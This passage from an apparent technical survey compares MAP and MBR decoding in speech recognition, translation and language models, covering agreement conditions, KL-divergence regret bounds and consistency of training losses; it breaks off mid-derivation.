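MAP and MBR decoding returned the same sentence for 73.5% to 95.8% of segments (stretches of speech that the recogniser transcribes as one unit) on the three speech tasks that Schlüter and colleagues tested in 2010. The tasks were Wall Street Journal sentences with a 5,000-word vocabulary, and European Parliament speeches in Spanish and in English. For each segment, the researchers took a list of 10,000 hypotheses from the recogniser, checked the three conditions proved above, and then compared the two decisions.

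| Task | Words per segment | Agreement proved | Agreement observed | Word error rate, MAP | Word error rate, MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 16.4 | 81.9% | 95.8% | 3.95% | 3.78% |
| Parliament, Spanish | 37.2 | 34.4% | 79.4% | 9.63% | 9.49% |
| Parliament, English | 39.1 | 20.0% | 73.5% | 9.77% | 9.67% |

The observed figures may slightly understate how often MAP and MBR decoding agreed, because a segment counts as agreement only if MAP decoding, MBR decoding over the list and the repeated alignment method all gave the same sentence.

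Most of the segments where agreement can be proven satisfy the one-half rule, which covers 76.6% of the Wall Street Journal segments, 28.9% of the Spanish ones and 16.3% of the English ones. The weaker condition for whole-number losses adds only 4 to 6 percentage points on each task. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Where none held, MAP and MBR decoding still made the same decision for 77% of the Wall Street Journal segments and about two thirds of the parliamentary ones. On those segments, though, neither of the two MBR methods is guaranteed to find the sentence with the lowest risk overall, so exact MBR decoding might have disagreed with MAP decoding more often.

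The proved shares are probably somewhat too high, because rescaling each list's probabilities to sum to one lets some segments pass a test they would fail under the full posterior. The effect should be larger for the parliamentary speeches. As Mangu and colleagues point out, the number of possible sentences grows roughly exponentially with length, so a list of fixed size misses more of the posterior when segments are long. Rescaling doesn't change which candidate on the list has the lowest risk, but including the missing hypotheses could, since each would affect every candidate's risk.

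### A small gain from a few segments

MBR decoding can lower the error rate only on segments where its output differs from MAP decoding's. On the Wall Street Journal task, these were 4.2% of the segments, or about 31 out of 740. MBR decoding lowered their word error rate from 16.6% to 13.2%, about 20 fewer errors in a test set of 12,137 words. A difference that small could be due to chance. Even a perfect transcript of all 31 segments would only have brought the overall rate down to about 3.2%, because the rest of the errors were in segments where the rules agreed.

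The parliamentary speeches left much more room for improvement, but MBR decoding reduced errors only slightly. The two rules disagreed on about a fifth of the Spanish segments and a quarter of the English ones. On these segments, MBR decoding lowered the error rate from 14.3% to 13.8% in Spanish and from 12.9% to 12.6% in English. The overall relative reductions were 1.5% and 1.0%, compared with 4.3% on the Wall Street Journal task, where the rules disagreed less often.

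Transcripts also tend to be more reliable when the two rules agree. On the Wall Street Journal task, the word error rate was 3.3% where the decisions matched and 16.6% where they didn't. The parliamentary tasks show the same pattern with a smaller gap. A system that computes both outputs could therefore flag a segment for checking when the two differ.

### The error rate above which the choice can matter

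Schlüter and colleagues turn the one-half rule into a rough threshold for the word error rate. Suppose a segment has M words and the model gives each word of the MAP output the same probability q. The whole sentence then has probability q^M, and the one-half rule applies as long as

q^M ≥ 1/2, or q ≥ (1/2)^(1/M)

If the model's probabilities match its accuracy, the word error rate r is 1 − q. The rule therefore covers a typical segment as long as

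r ≤ 1 − (1/2)^(1/M)

The threshold is 4.1% for the 16.4-word segments of the Wall Street Journal task, just above the recogniser's actual error rate of 3.95%. For the parliamentary segments it is about 1.8%, and the actual error rates were more than five times as high. The threshold is much higher for shorter segments, at 6.7% for ten words and 12.9% for five.

The condition R(m) ≤ 1/2 gives a simpler estimate. With M words and an error rate of r, the expected number of errors is rM, so the condition holds up to r = 1/(2M), which is 3.0% for 16.4 words. As Schlüter and colleagues note, the two estimates converge for long segments, because both go to zero, but the first remains about 1.4 times the second.

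The proof covers an average segment only up to the threshold, but the two rules can agree well above it. At five times the threshold, they still agreed on about three quarters of the parliamentary segments, partly because errors are not spread evenly. Suppose half of a set of 20-word segments have a 1% chance of error per word and the other half 15%. The average error rate is 8%, far above the threshold of 3.4%. But the MAP output has a probability of 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 on each of the easier segments, so the one-half rule still applies to half of the set.

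In the parliamentary tasks, segments with R(m) ≤ 1/2 averaged about 16 words, while those that met no condition averaged 47 to 49. Schlüter and colleagues see this difference as support for an earlier proposal to cut long segments into shorter ones and make a separate decision for each.

### Tagging, simulations and conversational speech

In 2004, Ney and colleagues found no benefit from matching the decoding rule to the loss in part-of-speech tagging. They tagged English and German newspaper text using both MAP decoding and the rule that picks the most probable tag at each position. With a generative model, which assigns a joint probability to words and tags, the two rules had the same error rates, 3.5% on English and 5.4% on German. With a direct model, which predicts each tag from the surrounding words and the previous tags, the per-position rule was slightly worse, with error rates of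 3.3% on English and 5.6% on German, compared with 3.0% and 5.4% for MAP decoding. The differences were not significant in a bootstrap test.

Under the true posterior, no rule has a lower expected number of wrong tags than the per-position rule. Its higher error rate with the direct model must therefore come from chance or from errors in the model's probabilities. With that model, the per-position rule tended to tag present-tense verbs as infinitives, while MAP decoding often tagged adverbs as prepositions or adjectives.

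Ney and colleagues speculated that the two rules might always perform alike when error rates are small. The threshold above gives some support to this, but suggests a lower limit on the error rate. The English test sentences averaged about 25 tokens, which gives a threshold of 2.8%, and the German ones about 18, which gives 3.8%. All the error rates were above these thresholds, but the per-position rule still brought no gain.

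Two later papers from the same group report similar results. In *On the Relationship Between Bayes Risk and Word Error Rate in ASR*, Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney (2011) extended the speech experiments to four tasks and again found that the two rules made the same decision for most test samples, especially at lower error rates. *Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* adds simulations of string recognition under edit distance, which support the expectation that improvements will be considerable when the initial error rate is high.

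On two test sets of telephone conversations from the Switchboard corpus, Mangu and colleagues reduced the word error rate from 38.5% to 37.3% and from 42.9% to 41.6%. The first reduction was significant at the 0.0001 level. On that set, the share of sentences with at least one error rose slightly, from 65.3% to 65.8%, as expected from a rule that minimises word errors rather than sentence errors. Utterances in this corpus average about 8 words, for which the threshold is 8.3%, so these recognisers' error rates were far above it. These reductions are larger in absolute terms than any in the 2010 experiments, but they removed only about 3% of the errors.

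Mangu and colleagues used lattices, which are compact graphs that hold far more hypotheses than a list. When they used lists of up to 300 hypotheses, the gain on the first set halved to 0.6 points. Half of the lost gain had come from better estimates of the word probabilities, and half from being able to build a sentence that was not on the list. The 2010 experiments also used lists, so they may understate what MBR decoding can achieve. However, those lists were much longer, and the alignment method, which can also build new sentences, did no better there than choosing from the list.

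Results on radio and television news complicate the link with error rates. The overall word error rate fell from 33.1% to 32.5%. It fell from 13.0% to 11.9% on clean read speech but stayed at 42.1% on telephone speech. Utterance length predicted the size of the reduction better, as the one-half rule would suggest. The rate fell by 0.7 points on utterances of more than 25 words and by 0.3 points on shorter ones.

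### Sampled MBR decoding with Whisper

Jinnai's 2025 study of current recognisers shows much bigger effects, in both directions. On clean read English, MBR decoding cut Whisper large-v3's word error rate from 3.6% to 2.9%. That is a relative reduction of about 19%, compared with a relative reduction of 4.3% on the Wall Street Journal task at a similar error rate. MBR decoding also did better at all nine levels of noise that Jinnai added to this kind of recording. When speech and noise were equally loud, it cut the error rate from 8.2% to 5.7%. It also lowered the error rate in each of seven other languages, for example from 18.0% to 14.2% in Hindi. The exception was the noisy meeting recordings from the AMI corpus, where the error rate rose by about half.

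These results don't test the theorem, which compares the most probable sentence with the one that has the lowest expected edit distance. Jinnai's baseline was beam search, which can miss the most probable sentence. The utility was BLEU, which does not correspond to a metric loss, so MBR decoding could differ from MAP decoding even when one sentence had more than half of the posterior probability. Jinnai measured error rates, but not the probabilities in the theorem's conditions or the share of utterances on which the two methods agreed. Recording the probability of the beam-search output would take little extra work.

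Some of MBR decoding's gain on clean speech seems to come from faults in beam search output rather than from the difference between sentence errors and word errors. When Jinnai widened the beam from 1 to 20, Whisper-small's word error rate rose from 6.7% to 8.5%, whereas with MBR decoding it was 4.9%. A mismatch between two reasonable losses probably would not, by itself, make a more thorough search raise the error rate this much.

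On AMI, MBR decoding did much worse than beam search on utterances shorter than six words, which fits Jinnai's explanation that BLEU cannot distinguish between candidates on very short utterances. Edit distance would not have this problem on one-word utterances. If every candidate is a single word, the edit distance between two different candidates is always 1, so MBR decoding must return the most probable word, as MAP decoding does. The failure on these utterances therefore comes from using BLEU. With MBR decoding, AMI results also improved slightly on a learned translation metric but got worse on a measure of distance in meaning.

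Another puzzle is that beam search gave identical scores at widths of 1, 5 and 20 on the AMI recordings and in all seven other languages. Jinnai checked the logs and attributes this to Whisper's very peaked distributions, in which choosing the most probable token at each step already produces the best sentence. This explanation fits poorly with Whisper-small's results on clean speech, where the width mattered a good deal. The distributions also can't be so peaked that all samples are the same. On a subset of the clean recordings, beam search had an error rate of 4.2%, but picking the best of the 64 samples for each utterance would have given 1.3%. The most probable sentence can easily have less than half of the posterior probability.

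In a later test on a different recogniser, Parakeet, MBR decoding gave consistently worse word error rates than plain beam search. Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026), in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, used MBR decoding to re-rank Parakeet's beam-search hypotheses on scientific talks, and they left it out of their system. The candidates came from beam search instead of random sampling, and the system transcribed the talks live, in short chunks, so this is not a replication of Jinnai's study.

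### Agreement depends on how peaked the posterior is

Two systems can rank all hypotheses in the same order and still differ in how often MAP and MBR decoding agree. In the example by Xu and colleagues, the sentences ABC, ADX and ADY have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and MAP and MBR disagree. Cubing these probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23. The order is unchanged, but ABC now has a probability above one half, so by the one-half rule MAP and MBR both return it.

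Older types of speech recogniser need their probabilities flattened because their raw acoustic scores are too extreme. Mangu and colleagues got their best results by dividing the acoustic log-probabilities by 12, a value they chose on separate data. Without enough flattening, the MAP output has nearly all of the probability, so MBR decoding returns it too. High agreement between the two rules can therefore mean that a recogniser is accurate, or only that its probabilities are too extreme.

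*The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (Novosad, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives the clearest recent example. It tests a speech recogniser trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the model predicts a token or a blank for each short slice of audio. The baseline was greedy decoding, which approximates MAP decoding by taking the most probable token in each slice. MBR decoding used up to 128 candidates per utterance and counted errors in characters. Its choice differed from the greedy output on only 11 of 2,864 utterances (0.4%) when it weighted candidates by the model's own probabilities, and on 442 (15.4%) when it weighted them equally.

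Despite the near-perfect agreement, there were better candidates than the greedy outputs. The greedy outputs had a word error rate of 6.0%, while picking the best candidate for each utterance would have given 3.5%. Flattening the CTC probabilities barely helped. In a test with 16 candidates, the best setting lowered the error rate from 6.02% to 5.99%, which was not statistically significant.

MBR decoding did help when Novosad weighted each candidate by its plausibility as English according to RoBERTa, a language model trained on text. With these weights suitably flattened, the word error rate on held-out recordings fell from 5.96% to 5.42%. Much of the improvement came from the decision rule. On the development recordings, returning the candidate with the best combined score from the two models gave an error rate of 5.89%, while MBR decoding with the RoBERTa weights gave 5.53%. The flattening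 was essential, because with 16 candidates and unflattened weights, MBR decoding had an error rate of 7.93%, well above the greedy baseline.

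## When the model's probabilities are wrong

The conditions under which MAP and MBR decoding agree apply to any probabilities, including wrong ones. If a recogniser gives a sentence a probability of 0.9 when its true probability is 0.2, both rules return that sentence, which may be far from the best choice. From here on, p(v) is the true posterior and q(v) is the model posterior, the only one a decoder can compute.

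### A margin above one half

The simplest repair is to require a higher model probability. Suppose that for every event, meaning any set of sequences, the model's probability is within e of the true one. If the top sequence m has a model probability of at least 1/2 + e, then

p(m) ≥ q(m) − e ≥ 1/2

and the one-half rule applies to the true posterior. With e = 0.1, the threshold is 0.6. Above it, m is the best output for every metric loss, however wrong the model is about the other sequences.

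The weaker condition for whole-number losses needs a margin of 2e. The sum 2p(m) + S − M is the probability of m plus the probability of a larger event, which consists of m and all its neighbours except the most likely one. Each probability can be off by up to e, so the model's sum must be at least 1 + 2e. In the earlier example the sum is 1.05, so e can be at most 0.025.

The smallest e that covers every event is the total variation distance between p and q, which is half the sum of |p(v) − q(v)| over all sequences. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence KL(p‖q). If D is 0.02 on some input, e is at most 0.1 there. If 0.02 is only the average over inputs, at most a quarter of them can have a divergence above 0.08, and e is at most 0.2 on the rest.

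We can't observe e for a single recording, because it comes with one correct transcript and not a distribution, but a test set provides some evidence. If the returned sentence is exactly right on 95% of inputs, p(m) averages about 0.95, so it can be below 1/2 on at most 10% of inputs. Each of those inputs has an error probability above 1/2, and the average over all inputs is only 0.05. In general, if the sentence error rate is a, the one-half rule holds under the true posterior on at least 1 − 2a of inputs. This bound is uninformative for the Switchboard recogniser of Mangu and colleagues, which got about 65% of sentences wrong.

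### From KL divergence to extra errors

MAP decoding with the true posterior has the lowest possible probability of error, known as the Bayes error. With the model posterior the probability of error may be higher, and the difference, Δ, is the regret under 0-1 loss. Ney began bounding Δ by statistical distances in 2003. He showed that it is at most twice the total variation distance, for the same reason that maximising a proxy with errors of up to e costs at most 2e. In 2013 Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and colleagues found the best possible bound in terms of KL divergence:

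D ≥ g(Δ), where g(Δ) = ½[(1 + Δ) log(1 + Δ) + (1 − Δ) log(1 − Δ)]

Yang, Eminyan and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Statistical Bounds for Classification Error Mismatches with Constrained Bayes Error*, give a new proof that works by merging outcomes. A shorter proof is to find how close a model can be to the true distribution while still choosing the wrong sequence. Suppose the best sequence has true probability a, but the model ranks first a sequence with true probability b. The extra error on this input is a − b. The closest such model keeps all other probabilities unchanged and splits a + b equally between the two sequences, with slightly more for the wrong one. If s = a + b, its divergence from the true distribution is s·g((a − b)/s). This decreases as s grows, so the divergence is at least g(a − b), its value at s = 1. Because g is convex, the inequality still holds when the divergence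 and the extra error are each averaged over inputs.

For instance, suppose two transcripts have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the model gives them just under and just over 0.5, respectively. Choosing the transcript the model rates higher raises the probability of error by 20 percentage points, even though the model's divergence from the true distribution, D, is only 0.02. No bound that depends on D alone can therefore guarantee a smaller increase at this divergence.

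Near-ties like this one can't be common in a task with a low Bayes error, since even the best decision is wrong 40% of the time here. People transcribe speech with a word error rate below 1% in many conditions, so the Bayes error must be lower still. Yang and colleagues used this to tighten the bound. Let the Bayes error be at most t, and let w be the share of inputs on which the model's choice adds errors. On each of those inputs a + b is at most 1, so the extra error is at least 1 minus twice the Bayes error there. Averaging gives w ≤ Δ + 2t. All the extra error has to come from this limited share of inputs, so the mistakes on them must be large ones, which require a larger divergence:

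D ≥ (Δ + 2t) · g(Δ/(Δ + 2t)), for Δ below 1 − 2t

With t = 0.01, a divergence of 0.02 now allows about 5 points of extra error instead of 20. Yang, Eminyan and colleagues (2025), in *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning*, add a straight-line version that is easier to work with:

D ≥ log(2 − 2t) · Δ + t(log(1 − t) + log t + 2 log 2)

The table gives the largest extra error that each bound permits, in percentage points.

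| KL divergence | No limit on Bayes error | Bayes error at most 1% | Straight-line version, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.02 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.20 | 61.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |

The straight-line bound is accurate for poor models but loose for good ones. The curved bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. When Yang and colleagues generated random pairs of distributions with 7 classes and 15 observations, some pairs came right up to the curved bound. Some also did when they assumed a perfect acoustic model, with all the error in the language model.

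For sequences, the 2025 paper assumes a fixed length N, counts errors per position and uses MBR decoding under Hamming loss. The divergence between two distributions over whole sequences is at least as large as the divergence between their probabilities for the symbol at any one position. It is therefore at least as large as the average over positions, so the bounds above also apply to the average extra error rate. If the Bayes error per symbol is at most 1%, a sequence-level divergence of 0.02 allows up to about 5 extra wrong symbols per hundred.

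A divergence of 0.02 is very small for a whole sentence, though. A model with that divergence per symbol reaches 0.4 over 20 independent symbols. The sequence bound then permits an extra error rate of 63%, whereas applying the single-symbol bound at each position gives 5%. Averaging over positions discards a factor of N in this case. When the sequence divergence exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, the sequence bound permits any error rate.

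Yang and colleagues also show that, again assuming a perfect acoustic model, word error rate is at most a linear function of the log of a language model's perplexity (the exponential of its average negative log-probability on text). The proof replaces edit distance with Hamming distance, which is never smaller than edit distance when the hypothesis is no longer than the reference. The constant in the function is unknown because it depends on the entropy of the true distribution. For the same reason, a developer can't calculate D from a test set, which gives only the sum of D and that entropy. The result helps to explain why recognisers with better language models tend to make fewer word errors, but it doesn't predict an error rate.

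### Why the most probable translation can be bad

In translation, the Bayes error for an exact match is close to 1, so these bounds are of little use. A long sentence has many acceptable translations, and each gets a tiny share of the probability. Suppose 10,000 good translations share a probability of 0.999 equally and the empty string has the remaining 0.001. The empty string is then about ten times as probable as any good translation, so MAP decoding returns it. MBR decoding under any sensible utility avoids it, because the good translations resemble one another.

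This happened in the translation models that Stahlberg and Byrne searched exhaustively in 2019. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of sentences in their main model, and for 25.8% to 47.7% in three other systems that were stronger or built differently. In the main model, almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens had an empty most probable translation. When they banned translations shorter than a quarter of the source, the search returned many that were only slightly longer than that. Dividing the log-probability by the length fixed the average length, but exact search still scored 36.4 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences. When they gave exact search the length of the reference translation, it scored 37.9. Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which they thought failed to account for whether a translation covers the source.

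Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the decoding rule. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models for German, Sinhala and Nepali, to and from English. On news text, the German samples together covered only 7% to 9% of the probability on average. For the other two languages, on test text unlike the training data, they covered less than 1%. For 87% of the Sinhala sentences translated into English, all 1,000 samples were different. They argued that when any one translation has so little probability, choosing the most probable one (the mode) is essentially arbitrary. The empty string was also rare in absolute terms. Depending on the language pair, it appeared in the samples for 3% to 33% of these test sentences, and for those sentences it averaged only 1.2 occurrences per 1,000 samples.

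The samples also matched human translations in length and word frequency better than beam search outputs did, which suggests that the models had learned a reasonable distribution with a bad mode. With 30 samples, MBR decoding beat beam search on METEOR by 26.0 to 24.3 for Sinhala and Nepali but lost by 34.4 to 37.1 for German. MBR decoding also used METEOR as its utility, so the comparison probably favours it.

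Even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode, meaning that its most probable output is a bad one. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine replacing a small share, ε, of the training examples with one of ten fixed bad outputs, such as an empty string. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, the model's mode is good as long as ε is below 1/3. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, ε would have to be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. A bad output can be the mode even when a sampler would almost never produce one, because the bad outputs' probability is divided among only ten strings, while the good outputs' probability is spread over far more.

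Other kinds of noise hurt sampling instead. Yoshida and colleagues consider 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. A random sample has ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none, but the most probable story is free of errors. Good samples therefore don't guarantee a good mode, or vice versa.

### The mode in large language models

Yoshida and colleagues also ran an exact search on language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions as prompts. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA, a model without instruction tuning. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to answer users. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, it often repeated the prompt, and 46 of Alpaca's most probable responses were a placeholder meaning "no output". The prompts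 that gave LLaMA a non-empty most probable response mostly asked for a fact with one right answer, as the explanation based on the number of good outputs predicts.

No one appears to have published a comparable search on a model from 2025 or 2026. One reason is the computation required. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the most probable output is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every model. The proof constructs a model that first writes random bits, which assign truth values to the variables in a logical formula. If these values satisfy the formula, the output ends there. Otherwise the model keeps writing, which lowers the output's probability. The most probable output therefore satisfies the formula whenever that is possible, so a fast search would solve Boolean satisfiability, a well-known NP-hard problem. This result concerns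 the worst case, and pruning made exact search feasible on the real models above.

*Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) still lists empty, repetitive and copied outputs as failures of high-probability decoding, but the work it cites for this is from 2017 to 2020 and concerns older translation models. The newer evidence is indirect, and some of it suggests the problem has shrunk. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among at each step. Tuning a model to follow instructions and human preferences typically divides this factor by two to five, and in one example it fell from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. If these values held for 20 tokens, a typical output would have a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10²¹ before tuning and 1 in 38 after it. A rare empty answer would then be much less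 likely to be the most probable output after tuning.

A model may concentrate its probability on one answer and still be wrong. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares 15 models before and after instruction tuning on choosing an integer from a range. Tuning made all 15 distributions less uniform. Gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability slightly below the even share of 1/30 before tuning, and 0.9996 after. Another model's most likely number was 17 before tuning, at 0.178, and 15 afterwards, at 0.993. The question has no correct answer, so an even spread is only a reference point. But both tuned models would easily pass the one-half rule, and a threshold of 1/2 + e would catch the problem only if someone knew that e was close to 1.

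Comparisons of beam widths are weaker evidence about the mode than they seem. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that a beam of 5 consistently gave better translations than sampling for translation systems built on large language models. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) also describes beams of 3 to 5 as generally helpful, and cites older work showing that quality drops with much wider ones. Eikema and Aziz had already found that beam search beat single random samples on models whose modes were probably often empty. A narrow beam may do well because it misses the mode, as in Stahlberg and Byrne's system.

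In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 reasoning questions. They found no benefit from widening a beam that ranked partial answers by perplexity, that is, by probability. Their explanation is that a wider beam has more chances to select an answer whose score is too high by luck. The width at which this outweighs the benefit of a wider search depends on how far good answers outscore bad ones relative to the noise in the scores. When a model trained to judge reasoning steps did the scoring instead, the widest beam they tested worked best.

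*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) concludes that it is better to use probability to filter out bad answers than to maximise it. It labelled answers as correct if their log-probability exceeded a threshold, and the labels became less accurate once the threshold rose above −1.0. Raising the threshold relabels the answers just above the old one as incorrect, which lowers accuracy only if most of them were correct. The result therefore suggests that answers with a log-probability around −1.0 or slightly higher were mostly correct. It doesn't show that the most probable answers are bad.

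### A regret bound for sampled MBR decoding

Sampled MBR decoding works without a probable mode but still depends on the model's probabilities. Ichihara and colleagues bound its regret for a utility between 0 and 1. Let u_h(y) be the expected utility of y under the human distribution, which plays the part of the true posterior. Let u_m(y) be the same under the model, and û(y) the average over n samples from the model. If y* is the output with the highest u_h and ŷ the one with the highest û, then

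u_h(y*) − u_h(ŷ) ≤ [u_h(y*) − u_m(y*)] + [u_m(y*) − û(y*)] + [û(ŷ) − u_m(ŷ)] + [u_m(ŷ) − u_h(ŷ)]

The inequality leaves out û(y*) − û(ŷ), which cannot be positive if ŷ has the highest sample average. The two middle brackets are sampling errors, and the outer two come from the difference between the model and people. Bounding each of them gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W

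The first term is the usual error of an average over n samples. The second term accounts for how ŷ was selected. It was chosen for its high average, so that average is probably too high. To control this overestimate for all possible outputs at once, Ichihara and colleagues assume that the utility is an inner product, u(y, y′) = α(y)·α(y′), where α turns each output into a vector of d numbers. W is a Wasserstein distance between the human and model distributions, explained below.

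The inner-product assumption holds for similarity scores computed directly from sentence embeddings. Ichihara and colleagues say it also holds for BERTScore, but this is doubtful because BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other text. They acknowledge that the assumption fails for COMET and MetricX, two leading learned metrics for translation. It also fails for BLEU, because BLEU is not symmetric.

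With embeddings of 768 dimensions, a common size, the term (36/n)√(d log d) falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 2,570. Utility never exceeds 1, so the theorem's bound is uninformative for smaller n. At n = 64, this term alone is about 40. The theorem therefore gives a rate of improvement but no guarantee at the sample sizes people use. Ichihara and colleagues present a simulation as support, but it uses d = 4, which makes the term 0.17 at 500 samples. With 768 dimensions, it would be 5.1.

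The factor of 1/n also looks too favourable. It comes from a textbook inequality that appears to involve the length of a vector with one entry per sample. That length can grow as √n, but the proof uses the maximum utility in its place. If the inequality does involve that length, the term shrinks only as 1/√n, and with the same constants it would take about 6.6 million samples to bring it below 1.

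The inner-product assumption still gives a much more useful bound, although the argument for it is not in the paper. Because u(y, y) is at most 1, every vector α(y) has length at most 1. The expected distance between the mean of n sampled vectors and its expected value is then at most 1/√n, whatever the dimension. Since utilities are never negative, α(y*) and α(ŷ) are at most √2 apart. The expected regret from sampling is therefore at most √(2/n), which is 0.18 with 64 samples and 0.10 with 200.

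Both bounds need y* to be among the candidates. The paper's decoder doesn't ensure this, because its candidates are the n samples themselves. In the example by Xu and colleagues, the best output, ADC, is never sampled, however large n is. If the utility is the share of matching positions, which is an inner product, the regret never falls below 0.033, even with a perfect model, although the bound goes to zero as n grows. A correct bound needs an extra term to account for the best output being missing from the candidates.

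More samples don't reduce 2W either. W is the lowest average cost of turning the model's distribution into the human one by moving probability between outputs. The cost of moving probability from one output to another is an upper limit on how much any candidate's utility can change when the second replaces the first as the reference. If every move costs 1, W is the total variation distance, and a KL divergence of 0.02 adds at most 0.2 to the regret. W can be far smaller when the model's errors are between similar outputs. Suppose a model puts 0.4 too much probability on a translation with "sofa" and 0.4 too little on the same translation with "couch", and replacing one with the other as the reference changes no candidate's utility by more than 0.05. Then W is at most 0.02 and adds at most 0.04 to the regret, compared with 0.8 if every move cost 1. An error in the utility itself would add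 a further term.

Computing W exactly would mean going through every possible sentence, so Ichihara and colleagues also analyse a simplified model that reproduces the frequencies in |D| human outputs. For this model, 4√(log(1/δ)/|D|) replaces the distance term. Because their analysis fixes the input, |D| is the number of human outputs for that one input, although they present it as the size of the training set. A translation dataset often has only one human output per sentence.

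For this simplified model they compare MBR decoding with a sampled form of MAP decoding that returns the most frequent sample. The MAP bound is 8√(log(1/δ)/n) + 8√(log(1/δ)/|D|). The MBR bound has 4 in place of each 8, plus the term with d. With unlimited samples, the MBR bound is half the MAP bound. With unlimited human data, it is smaller only when

n ≥ 81 d log d / log(1/δ)

For 768 dimensions and δ = 0.05, that takes about 138,000 samples. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the comparison may help explain why MBR decoding often does better in practice, but those experiments used far fewer samples.

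The two regrets are also in different units. MBR regret is lost utility, while MAP regret is the gap in probability between the most probable output and the chosen one. If the most probable version of a long translation has probability 0.001, the MAP regret cannot exceed 0.001, even if the decoder returns gibberish. A separate result in the paper measures both outputs by utility and shows that the utility lost by MAP decoding is at most the gap between the two outputs' expected utilities under the model, plus terms that shrink as n and |D| grow. A system can estimate that gap from its own samples, though the result again assumes the simplified model.

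## Training losses that stand in for the task loss

A decoder works with the probabilities or scores the model learned, and learning them also involves a surrogate. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, but the number of word errors stays constant until the output changes, and then it jumps. Developers therefore minimise a smoother quantity, the training loss, and rely on the task loss falling with it.

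A training loss is consistent for a task loss if minimising the first also minimises the second, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function of the input. Such a model can treat every input separately, so it's enough to check consistency for one posterior at a time. Consistency also depends on the decoding rule, since the same trained model may reach the lowest possible task loss under MBR decoding but not under MAP decoding.

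### Cross-entropy recovers the posterior

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, equals −log q(v) when the correct output is v and the model gives it probability q(v). Its average over the true posterior p is

−Σᵥ p(v) log q(v) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest when q is the true posterior. The argument also covers next-token training, because the log-probabilities of each token given the tokens before it add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence.

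A decoder that has the true posterior can compute the risk of any output under any loss, so cross-entropy followed by exact MBR decoding is consistent for every task loss. In *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019) prove a more general result, in which the same training loss can be used for many task losses by changing only the decoding step. Cross-entropy followed by MAP decoding is consistent for 0-1 loss but not for task losses in general, as *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019) notes.

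*On the inconsistency of separable losses for structured prediction* (Corro, 2023) shows the difference with an example. A tagger marks names in a two-word sentence, using B for the first word of a name, I for a later word of the same name and O for any other word. The posterior is a distribution over the five valid taggings.

| Tags | Probability | Chance that the tagging is wrong | Expected wrong tags |
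|---|---|---|---|
| B I | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| B B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| O B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| B O | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| O O | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.35 |

A model that minimises cross-entropy over whole taggings learns the probabilities in the second column. MAP decoding then returns B I, the best tagging under 0-1 loss, and MBR decoding under Hamming loss returns B B.

Corro examines a training loss that needs less computation because it treats each word as a separate classification problem and ignores the other tags. Its minimum gives the probability of each tag at each position, for example 0.65 for B on the first word and 0.40 for B on the second. The product is 0.26 for B B and 0.195 for B I, so the tagger returns B B even with unlimited data. Corro concludes that the loss is inconsistent, which here means inconsistent for 0-1 loss. If the task loss instead counts wrong tags,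 B B is the right answer, and training with this loss leads to the right answer whenever the most probable tags at each position form a valid sequence.

The same thing happens in Corro's second example, on dependency parsing, where the system picks a head for each word (the word it depends on grammatically). The three possible parses have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a model trained on each word separately picks one of the parses with probability 0.3. That parse has an expected 0.7 wrong heads, while the most probable parse has 0.9. Because parsers are usually scored on the share of correct heads, this may partly explain why separable losses do well in practice, a question Corro leaves open. It can't be the full explanation, since Corro also cites experiments in which a loss over whole parses gave better parsers.

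### Margin losses and the majority label

Margin losses train scores instead of probabilities. The model gives each output v a score f(v), and the decoder returns the output with the highest score. If y is correct, the max-margin loss is

S(f, y) = maxᵥ [L(v, y) + f(v)] − f(y)

The structured hinge loss extends the loss used in support vector machines from two classes to many. It reaches zero only when the correct output y outscores every other output by at least the task loss between them. It is never smaller than the task loss of the returned output. But when the posterior is uncertain, its lowest expected value can be well above the lowest expected task loss, and the scores that achieve it may not favour the best output.

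Take 0-1 loss with three or more classes. Give the most probable class, which has probability p, a score of t between 0 and 1, and give every other class a score of 0. The max-margin loss is 1 − t when the top class is correct and 1 + t otherwise, so its average is

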